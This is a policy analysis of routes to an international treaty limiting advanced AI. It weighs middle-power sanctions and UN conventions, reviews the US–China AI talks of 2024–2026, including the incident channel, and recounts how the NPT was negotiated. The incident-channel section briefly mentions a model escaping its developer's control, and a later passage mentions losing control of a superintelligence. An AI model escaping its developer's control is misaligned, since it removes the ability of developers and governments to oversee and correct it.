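Timing is the main weakness of this plan, as its authors acknowledge. If American or Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence is a few years away and will give them a decisive advantage, they may accept enormous economic losses to reach it. Sanctions would work best early, before superintelligence looks close, but that is also when it is hardest to persuade governments to accept the economic cost.

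The other difficulty is holding the coalition together. The United States could offer members separate deals or threaten them individually. It was already preparing to use such pressure in August 2026, according to Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The article describes a draft telling dozens of countries that they could not belong to both a US-led AI coalition and China's competing framework. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out that American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology. This gives Washington some control over part of what a coalition would want to withhold. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), expects AI to deepen an already dangerous dependence on the two powers.

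In reply to the point about separate deals, one of the proposal's authors has suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but puts more weight on conviction, because a government that expects superintelligence to end its country's independence at best would be hard to win over with a separate deal. Few governments appear to believe that today. Those that come to fear American or Chinese superintelligence also have a less demanding alternative. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI, build factories, robots and chips that will give them leverage, and then press for any superintelligence to be designed to refuse to crush them. A government that followed this advice would want to keep trading with the AI leaders and would have little reason to join an embargo.

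### Starting at the United Nations

Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would set its threshold at 10²¹ training operations, a thousandth of the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Every country would help write the rules that bind it, which addresses the main complaint against a treaty written by two powers, but both superpowers would still have to agree.

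A framework convention would make joining easier. States first accept broad aims and a procedure, then negotiate specific duties in later agreements called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour this form for AI, partly because separate treaties on separate problems could fragment the law. A framework convention is nearly the reverse of a bilateral-first treaty, because most states join before the difficult terms exist. But those terms then take time, and any state can decline them. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, its first with binding limits on emissions, entered into force only in 2005.

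The UN route also depends on governments that may not want it. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes the Trump administration as aggressively dismissing global governance of AI. He expects this to increase China's influence in international organisations, though those organisations may matter less. Every member also has a veto in forums that decide by consensus.

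Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants to combine the two routes by having Trump and Xi lead a global treaty inspired by the Baruch Plan. This would give a UN-style treaty the sponsors it needs, but it would also revive the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. In 1946, the plan asked the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, to accept inspection while the United States still had its own weapons. China has far fewer AI chips than the United States and could see a freeze in much the same way.

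### Whether the two powers would start, and on what

Waiting for the United States and China to go first may mean waiting indefinitely. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September 2026 summit between the two countries' leaders ended without a formal AI agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues against signing any agreement, because no one could tell an AI programme that complied from one that cheated. This is a serious objection to limits on research, but it goes too far for limits on large clusters of chips, which inspectors can find.

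The two governments could also agree only on what suits them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. That agenda might well keep the talks going. But the excluded subjects affect third countries most, because they determine which chips a country can buy and which models it can use. An agreement that left them out would give other governments little reason to join.

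Supporters of starting with the United States and China can answer that a coalition without them would not stop either of the leading developers. That is true at first, but the coalition's purpose is to change what the two countries want. Whether it succeeds depends on who joins. MIRI has argued that an agreement can work without every state if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The two superpowers have most of the chips and cloud services, but not the most advanced factories. A middle-power coalition that included Taiwan and the other main suppliers could therefore seriously slow both superpowers. Without those suppliers, it would have to rely on closing its markets.

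Middle powers could start to organise while the United States and China negotiate, and the prospect of sanctions might even speed up a US–China deal. The two routes would conflict later over the treaty's text. If middle powers wrote the terms first, the United States and China would be joining an agreement they had not drafted, and would almost certainly insist on renegotiating it.

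## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of AI incidents, and to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions. They made most of these commitments in September 2026 or later. They have not agreed to limit the AI that either may build, and neither has offered other countries a way to join.

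### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The United States said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, the subject that mattered most to China. No second round followed before Biden left office.

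In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, and it is still the clearest commitment on AI that both have confirmed. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so China became the fourth nuclear power to adopt the principle, without anyone negotiating a treaty.

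The Lima statement restricts only the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and does not limit which models either country may train. The two governments could presumably agree to this because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. Neither can verify that the other is complying. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and even an inspector inside one would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely confirmed the software's recommendation.

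### Busan, Beijing and the reported protocol

Donald Trump and Xi mostly discussed trade when they met in Busan on 30 October 2025. China's account of the meeting listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation, but the two leaders made no commitment on it.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders most likely agreed to hold talks on AI and left the rest open, though some outlets reported that they had signed a protocol. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Later events also count against a protocol. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.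 In September, the two governments announced that they were establishing a dialogue, which they would hardly have needed to do if a signed document already provided for one.

Diplomats and technology officials had gone to the Geneva talks, but by 2026 trade negotiators were coordinating the dialogue on AI, according to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters. The analysis says the trade teams took over because they meet often and have a stable channel, and that the dialogue will probably lean toward export controls and the governance of models. The next talks took place at a trade consultation in New York on 20 September, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its closing sentence.

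This arrangement could help a treaty, because negotiators who also handle tariffs can offer tariff concessions in exchange for a limit on AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks. The US Treasury does not test AI models, so any serious technical exchange would need to include people from outside it.

### Two texts for one agreement

On 24 September 2026, the morning of his Washington summit with Xi, Trump played down the chances of new AI guardrails. He said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Both governments nonetheless published commitments on AI at the end of the visit, the US in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and China through its State Council. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages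 together, and they match almost sentence for sentence.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
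| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Officials evidently negotiated these sentences together, and each side then put in its own word for the technology. The Chinese text doesn't use "super intelligence", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to the term. Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of it (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026).

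The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, since both governments mean AI in general, but a treaty would need a definition. Nothing published from the talks suggests that anyone has begun to write one.

AI was one of many items at the summit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists it alongside tariffs, Iran and the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo, and reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News found no major breakthrough overall, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

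### The incident channel

The incident channel is the only new mechanism in the September texts. The United States had proposed it in New York as an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what notice each side would give the other. Two months later, neither point had been settled. Bessent said that either government should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but no public statement named who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds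 Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the leaders met again.

Some commentators have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963. Under an agreement they signed in 1971, each had to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could start a war, and give advance notice of missile tests aimed beyond its own territory in the other's direction. A similar agreement on AI might require each government to report the theft of a model's weights or a model's escape from its developer's control. It might also require notice before a large training run, as in the second stage of MIRI's scenario. The channel announced in September seems to cover only things that have already gone wrong, so neither government would learn from it what the other was about to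 build.

Governments would also have to use the channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may be even more reluctant to send a warning about AI, because it would reveal an embarrassing weakness in their own safeguards and perhaps the abilities of an unreleased model. The developer would usually know about the problem first, and might not tell its own government quickly.

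### Bessent's account, and the missing Shenzhen text

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Most of what is known about the AI part of the meeting comes from Bessent, who spoke about it before and after.

On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He said this nine days before the meeting, and nothing published since confirms that the exchange took place. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue he outlined did not include a commitment to slow AI development.

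After the meeting, Bessent went further, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Such an agreement would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to every major military operation.

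China's account does not mention it. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xi was urging it, and the two had not agreed to it. The account records one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump gave a third version in an NBC interview, reported second-hand in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails and that they had not discussed what those would be.

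Neither government appears to have published an agreed text on AI from Shenzhen. China released its summary, the White House posted a round-up of Trump's Fox News interview, and APEC issued its own document, the Shenzhen Outlook. Bessent may have had a written text in mind when he used the phrase "when it says that both sides agree", but he may just have been speaking loosely. Until a text appears or Beijing confirms the military commitment, the only source for it is one American official.

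### Measured against a treaty

To count as a first step toward a multilateral treaty, a US–China agreement would have to limit AI development, or at least create a way to verify such a limit, and leave room for other states to join. The Geneva and Busan meetings produced no commitments to assess against these criteria. The other meetings compare as follows.

| Commitment | Does it limit development? | Could the other side check it? | Does it provide for other states? |
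|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (Lima, 2024) | No, it restricts one use | No | No |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (Beijing and Washington, 2026) | No | Yes, officials either meet or they don't | No |
| Channel for AI incidents (Washington, 2026) | No | Only if a concealed incident comes out later | No |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected by Bessent) | No | In part: each sees what it receives, but not what the other withholds | No |
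| Humans involved in major military actions (Shenzhen, according to Bessent) | No, it restricts military use | No | No |
| Minimum guardrails (Shenzhen, according to Trump) | Undefined | Undefined | No |

The exchange of testing methods is probably most useful to a future treaty, because a conditional treaty like Otto Barten's requires both governments to believe the same test results. A treaty that limits training compute, like MIRI's, requires each government to know where the other's chips are. None of the published commitments covers chip locations, and the United States tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

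### Opposite ideas of what should follow

The two governments also disagree about the step after a bilateral deal. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position in September, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

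China's position is nearly the reverse. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the US–China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and called the bilateral talks one important pathway (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards.

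Neither government has endorsed the plan to start with a bilateral agreement and then widen it. The United States accepts talks with China but rejects the global rules that are meant to follow. China wants a worldwide framework but doesn't say that the two powers should write it. China's position is easier to reconcile with the plan, but Beijing has given up very little by holding it so far. As long as the United States refuses global rules, China can call for them without saying which limits it would accept on its own developers, and its accounts of these meetings don't mention any.

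In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. The resolutions are not binding and date from Biden's presidency, but US support for them suggests that the American objection belongs to the present administration and may not outlast it.

### What the dialogue can achieve

The people who want the dialogue to produce constraints base their case on what the companies are building. They argue that an incident channel would fail in the case that matters most, because a warning that someone has lost control of a superintelligence would probably come too late to act on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that stricter regulation of frontier AI would need cooperation between the United States and China, although he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI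 power.

Both governments at first treated such proposals as a trick. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, and China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The tone has since softened, but even a well-drafted limit will be very hard to negotiate if each side suspects that it favours the other.

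Bessent wants the dialogue for crisis management, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" while the race continues. Much of what Knight and Singer or Godek and Elmgren recommend would fit that aim. But such talks have not always survived bad periods in the relationship. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime safety meetings that Godek and Elmgren take as their model over an unrelated dispute, Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The meetings resumed in 2024. The Geneva talks on AI had gone through only one round when the American government changed, and they then lapsed.

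R Street opposes signing any agreement, arguing that nobody could detect cheating, and Kratsios accepts a dialogue only if it leads to nothing larger. Sharing test methods is also risky, because a good test for dangerous abilities can show the other side how to bring them out. This is a fair reason for testers to be selective about what they exchange, but a weak objection to a channel for warnings, which reveals almost nothing until someone uses it. In the same interview, Bessent both praised the military agreement and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

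The crisis managers have so far got most of what they asked for, at least on paper, while the advocates of constraints have got nothing. A working channel might still help those advocates later, because officials who had handled an incident together would have a shared account of what went wrong and a reason to prevent the next one. But this is more a hope than a forecast, and both governments could just as easily conclude from having a channel that they have dealt with the problem.

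Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to take up tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, but does not mention AI. Even if they do not discuss limits on AI, the two leaders could agree on what counts as an AI incident and which offices would report one.

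## How the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1965–1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known case of two rival powers drafting an agreement together and then persuading most of the world to accept it. The United States and the Soviet Union settled its central articles in private in late 1966, presented a draft to other states in August 1967 and opened the treaty for signature on 1 July 1968. Other countries changed a good deal of the draft, but the two powers never let them reopen the articles on which states may have nuclear weapons.

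### The bargain and the committee

The treaty divides countries into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may join as nuclear-weapon states. Those that join promise under Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. Every other party promises under Article II not to acquire them, and agrees under Article III to safeguards, which are IAEA inspections of its civil nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate on disarmament.

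The United States and the Soviet Union mainly wanted the treaty to stop the spread of the bomb, and they conceded much of the rest to win votes. Diplomats now tend to describe non-proliferation, peaceful energy and disarmament as three equal pillars. *Nuclear Policy 101* (2021), a set of teaching notes, calls this view convenient but misleading, and the archives seem to support this. *Selected key documents from UK state papers* notes how little the negotiators worried about Articles IV and VI, which cover peaceful energy and disarmament.

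The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee. They had chosen its members in 1961 after four months of bargaining, and the UN General Assembly simply endorsed the list. Each alliance had five seats, though France left its seat empty. The eight members outside the alliances were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). China, West Germany and Japan had no seat.

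The American and Soviet delegates were the committee's permanent co-chairmen. Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) draws on his years in the Egyptian delegation to show how much influence this gave them. The committee took no votes, and it could meet informally only if both co-chairmen agreed, which they seldom did. In 1966 they ignored Canada's suggestion that members meet every week or two to write a text together. Once they had a joint draft, they took turns defending it, and at one point hinted heatedly that countries refusing to join might suffer in their civil nuclear programmes.

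Even so, other countries had set the terms of reference. In 1961 the General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty of this kind. In November 1965 it set five principles for the negotiation, including that the treaty should have no loopholes and should strike "an acceptable balance" between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states. The two powers wrote their text under this mandate, and several members of the committee quoted it back at them.

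### Two drafts and a NATO fleet

Third countries also helped restart the talks. In June 1965 the UN Disarmament Commission voted 83 to 1 to reconvene the committee. The Soviet Union abstained, but according to Shaker most delegations in Geneva thought the size of the vote had brought it back to the talks.

The United States presented a draft on 17 August 1965, after a quarrel with its allies. Washington had been promoting a multilateral force (MLF), a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The aim was to give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without a bomb of its own, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents. The American draft left open the possibility of such a force one day firing its weapons by majority vote, without an American veto. Britain wanted to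 rule this out and criticised the draft in front of the whole committee.

The Soviet draft, dated 24 September 1965, would have banned any shared NATO nuclear force, and it contained nothing on inspection. In March 1966 the United States offered amendments to reassure Moscow that NATO could not use the force's weapons without American consent. The amendments did not help, because the Soviet Union objected to any arrangement that gave West Germans access to nuclear weapons.

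Washington's position then lost support at home. In May 1966 the Senate passed a resolution in favour of a treaty without dissent, and senators had made clear in the hearings beforehand that they would not let American weapons go to the MLF. In September President Lyndon Johnson met the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, who seems to have been persuaded, or simply told, that the MLF was blocking a treaty.

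### The private settlement of late 1966

That autumn the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued about whether the treaty should forbid transfers of nuclear weapons to NATO itself as well as to its members. Gromyko held that the alliance was a sixteenth entity, separate from its fifteen members, and wanted the ban to cover it. Rusk answered that he could not imagine giving weapons to an alliance without giving them to its members, according to an American record in the National Security Archive.

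Documents listed in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2000) show that officials from the two countries had been working on the wording since September. On 10 October, Johnson and Rusk strongly indicated to Gromyko that the United States would no longer insist on keeping a shared force possible. Six days later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Johnson that the latest American wording differed from Gromyko's but that there was "a reasonable chance" the Soviets would accept it or ask for small changes (the Miller Center's *A Paragraph on Nonproliferation* (1966)). By mid-December the United States had draft articles to show its allies.

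The resulting Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". An alliance counts as a recipient, so the ban covered NATO itself as well as its fifteen members, as Gromyko had wanted, and it ruled out the MLF. But neither Article I nor Article II mentions alliances. American officials assured West Germany that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, including NATO's existing nuclear stockpile arrangements. Under these, West German forces trained to deliver American bombs that would stay in American custody unless war broke out. The officials drew Moscow's attention to this interpretation no more than they had to.

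Leaving NATO's nuclear sharing unmentioned in the treaty made an agreement possible, but it did not end the dispute. After the Cold War, Russia took up the complaint again and made it a permanent part of its position, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025).

West Germany gave up the most under this settlement and had no part in the talks that produced it. When Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained in early 1967, one American official wrote a memorandum advising Washington to defend Rusk's October decision on its merits. He added that Washington was now "victimized" by its earlier record of supporting German interests (National Security Archive, 1967).

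### An article left blank

In 1967 the main dispute moved to inspections. France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries already had their own nuclear inspectors under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. They feared IAEA inspections would make Euratom's redundant and set back European unity. Euratom's non-nuclear members wanted its inspections recognised as equal to the IAEA's and wanted to be exempt from IAEA inspections, according to a history published by the IAEA. The Soviet Union saw this as letting NATO countries inspect themselves.

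The United States negotiated with both its allies and the Soviet Union, mostly outside the committee. Its representative toured European capitals, and in March 1967, after the committee had sat for only a month, the United States asked for a recess to consult its allies further. On 20 April, NATO approved resuming talks with Moscow. On 24 August, the American and Soviet co-chairmen presented separate but identical drafts, with Article III left blank. The Soviet Union had apparently insisted on separate documents to show that the two governments had equal standing.

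On 2 November the United States proposed the wording that settled the matter. Non-nuclear states would have to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but could do so "either individually or together with other States". Euratom's members could therefore negotiate as a group and keep Euratom's inspectors, whose work the IAEA would check. Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat, told his American counterparts in December that officials in Moscow took the proposal as an ultimatum. He also thought the two powers had only a month or two left, because the non-nuclear countries were uniting against them.

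Soviet approval reached Geneva on the morning of 18 January 1968, hours before the committee reconvened, and the co-chairmen presented a complete treaty that day. Italy's foreign ministry was reportedly in a "state of shock" at how quickly this happened. Italy, West Germany and Japan had complained that inspectors would visit their civil plants but not their American competitors' plants. Johnson had responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civil facilities to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer.

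### What other countries changed

Mexico proposed the most important amendments. It had led the negotiation of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. The Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* describes how Mexican diplomats used this standing in Geneva. On 19 September 1967 Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, called the August draft satisfactory on the whole but lacking in balance, and proposed four articles to correct the imbalance. American delegates reported home that many non-aligned countries would treat the response to Mexico's proposals as a test of whether the co-chairmen meant to force the text on them.

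*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018) collects documents that show how the two powers edited the disarmament article. Castañeda wanted the nuclear states to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" to end all nuclear tests, end the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and destroy existing stocks. Adrian Fisher, the American negotiator, would have preferred to strengthen the preamble, which creates no duties. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, saw no harm in an article, since "we will be negotiating here for many years" anyway.

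They then removed the list. The Americans also struck out the phrase about speed, which they feared other countries could use against them at a review conference. They wanted to mention verification, but the Soviets thought the word would arouse suspicion in an article meant to please non-nuclear countries. The two sides settled on "effective measures". In February 1968 Alva Myrdal of Sweden objected that the text had become much weaker. Her amendments added "at an early date" and put "nuclear" before "disarmament". The Americans accepted both, mainly to win over the non-aligned members, and the Soviets followed in March.

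The final treaty requires its parties to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline and no list of what to negotiate. Mexico had asked for more, but the August draft had contained no such duty.

| Subject | What other countries asked for | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) | Mexico: a "duty" on nuclear states to share technology | Parties "undertake to facilitate" exchanges, a verb Nigeria suggested |
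| Peaceful nuclear explosions, then an idea for digging canals and harbours (Article V) | Mexico: cheap access through an international body. Brazil: the right to make the devices | Access to any benefits, but no right to make the devices |
| Nuclear-free zones (Article VII) | Mexico: recognition of regional treaties | Granted |
| Reviews (Article VIII) | Japan, Sweden, Italy and Romania: regular conferences | One after five years, then every five years if a majority of parties want it |
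| Duration (Article X) | Italy and West Germany: a fixed term, where Washington wanted none | 25 years, after which the parties decide on an extension |

The treaty's fixed term gave non-nuclear states bargaining power when it ran out in 1995, although they then agreed, without a vote, to extend the treaty indefinitely. Exporters later restricted the most sensitive technology, which limited what Article IV delivered in practice.

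The co-chairmen refused every change to Articles I and II. Records of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee show that in October 1967 the Egyptian delegate pointed out a gap: the draft forbade nuclear states to help others get the bomb but placed no such ban on non-nuclear states. Article II still has no such ban, although Article III restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment. The objection was sound, and Egypt was not trying to wreck the treaty. But the two powers had reached this wording with great difficulty, and they judged that if they reopened it for a good reason, others would seek changes for bad ones.

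Only allies could influence the core terms, and only before the co-chairmen settled them. West Germany belonged to neither the committee nor the United Nations, but the United States put several West German suggestions into the draft, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967). When the West German defence minister still had problems with the treaty in July 1968, President Johnson joked that he had understood the Germans had "practically written" it.

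### Promises of protection, and a rival conference

Countries that gave up the bomb wanted protection from it. The simplest form was a promise by the nuclear states never to use nuclear weapons against them. The United States was willing to make this promise to non-nuclear parties to the treaty, provided they were not taking part in an attack backed by a nuclear state. The Soviet Union objected that this would protect West Germany, where American nuclear weapons were deployed. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed the promise because they feared it would set a precedent for further restrictions.

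The two powers and Britain therefore kept the subject out of the treaty and took it to the UN Security Council. The council adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968 by ten votes, with five abstentions, including those of India and Pakistan. The resolution welcomed the three states' intention to assist any non-nuclear party to the treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. The council's permanent members could veto such help, so it depended on states that might themselves be the attackers.

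Pakistan had meanwhile proposed a conference of non-nuclear states, with security guarantees at the top of its agenda. The General Assembly approved the idea in 1966 with only 48 votes in favour, 59 abstentions and India opposed. A year later, amid irritation with the slow work in Geneva, it won 110 votes. Washington and Moscow could no longer stop the conference, but they campaigned successfully to postpone it until August 1968, when the treaty had already opened for signature and critics could discuss the text but no longer change it. The postponement probably did more than any other manoeuvre in the negotiation to help the plan of settling terms between two powers first.

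### Through the General Assembly

The co-chairmen presented their first joint draft on 11 March 1968. The committee could not endorse it without unanimity, as Roshchin had already noted (*Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). He and his American counterpart therefore reported the text to the General Assembly in their own names, as the two powers would do again with later joint drafts.

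In New York, American officials planned to isolate the few countries close to a bomb, such as India, from the large majority that had no prospect of one and wanted security. They hoped to avoid amendments, but Mexico proposed some in May, on instructions from its president to change the text to widen support for it, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968). The State Department at first told its diplomats to join the Soviets in opposing amendments. A week later, Rusk and the Soviet deputy foreign minister agreed that they could accept minor changes if these won votes. The final text of 31 May strengthened Articles IV and V. The sponsors also softened their resolution so that the Assembly would "commend" the treaty instead of endorsing it.

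On 12 June 1968 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. France abstained, as did Brazil, Burma and India, three of the eight non-aligned countries that had taken part in the negotiation. García Robles wrote in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968) that Argentina and Brazil had told the Mexicans they valued the treaty but would not support a ban on peaceful nuclear explosions.

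### Who joined, and how long it took

More than fifty countries signed the treaty on the first day. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other countries had ratified it. Several of the most important countries took much longer to join.

| Country | Became a party | Why it waited |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1973 | Its prime minister would not give up the nuclear option for 25 years; a Labor government later did |
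| West Germany and Italy | 1975 | Fear of permanent second-class status; the terms for Euratom |
| Japan | 1976 | China's bomb; unequal inspections |
| South Africa | 1991 | It had built nuclear weapons, which it dismantled before joining |
| China and France | 1992 | Both had the bomb and rejected a treaty written by the superpowers |
| Argentina | 1995 | It wanted to be free to make peaceful nuclear explosives |
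| Brazil | 1998 | The same |
| India, Pakistan and Israel | Never | All three have built nuclear weapons |

In the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), American officials wrote that West Germany's many objections all stemmed from an unstated reluctance to give up access to nuclear arms for good without any progress toward reunification. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 made signing harder still. But staying out also became harder to defend as other countries joined. A West German paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive warned that the country's technical reasons for delay would look like a pretext once Italy, Switzerland and Japan had decided in favour. Willy Brandt signed the treaty in November 1969, soon after becoming chancellor, but West Germany did not ratify it until Euratom had its agreement with the IAEA.

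Refusals spread in the same way. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and Rusk expected Brazil's delay to hold back Argentina and Chile. By contrast, Israel's ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, said it would be a mistake to assure the Arab states that they faced no Israeli nuclear threat. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the other parties do not accept the withdrawal as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

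In the mid-1960s American intelligence counted as many as fifteen countries with reasons to build the bomb. Since 1968 only five have done so, including South Africa. The treaty probably deserves some credit, but how much is uncertain. American alliances gave West Germany and Japan protection that the NPT did not, and some scholars think leaders' domestic political interests mattered more than any international rule.

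### India's charge of discrimination

India argued that the treaty restricted countries without nuclear weapons but not those that had them. In April 1968 Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, told an American official that three things would change his mind: a freeze on the nuclear powers' forces, stronger guarantees against nuclear threats, and a single rule on peaceful nuclear explosives. He said "all nations should be permitted to design and manufacture" such explosives "or none should". Sarabhai did not advocate an Indian bomb, and he opposed a programme of nuclear explosions within his government.

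The charge is fair as a description of the text. Defenders of the treaty could reply that it did not create the inequality, and that a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours have none either. This was a good argument for most of the 95 governments that voted in favour, but a poor one for India, whose neighbour China had tested a bomb in 1964, rejected the treaty, and would count as a nuclear-weapon state if it ever joined. When Canada warned that India could lose aid and nuclear cooperation if it refused to sign, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi answered that, with China and Pakistan as neighbours, she saw no alternative to keeping open the option of building a bomb. A treaty with equal duties would not have satisfied her unless China had accepted it too.

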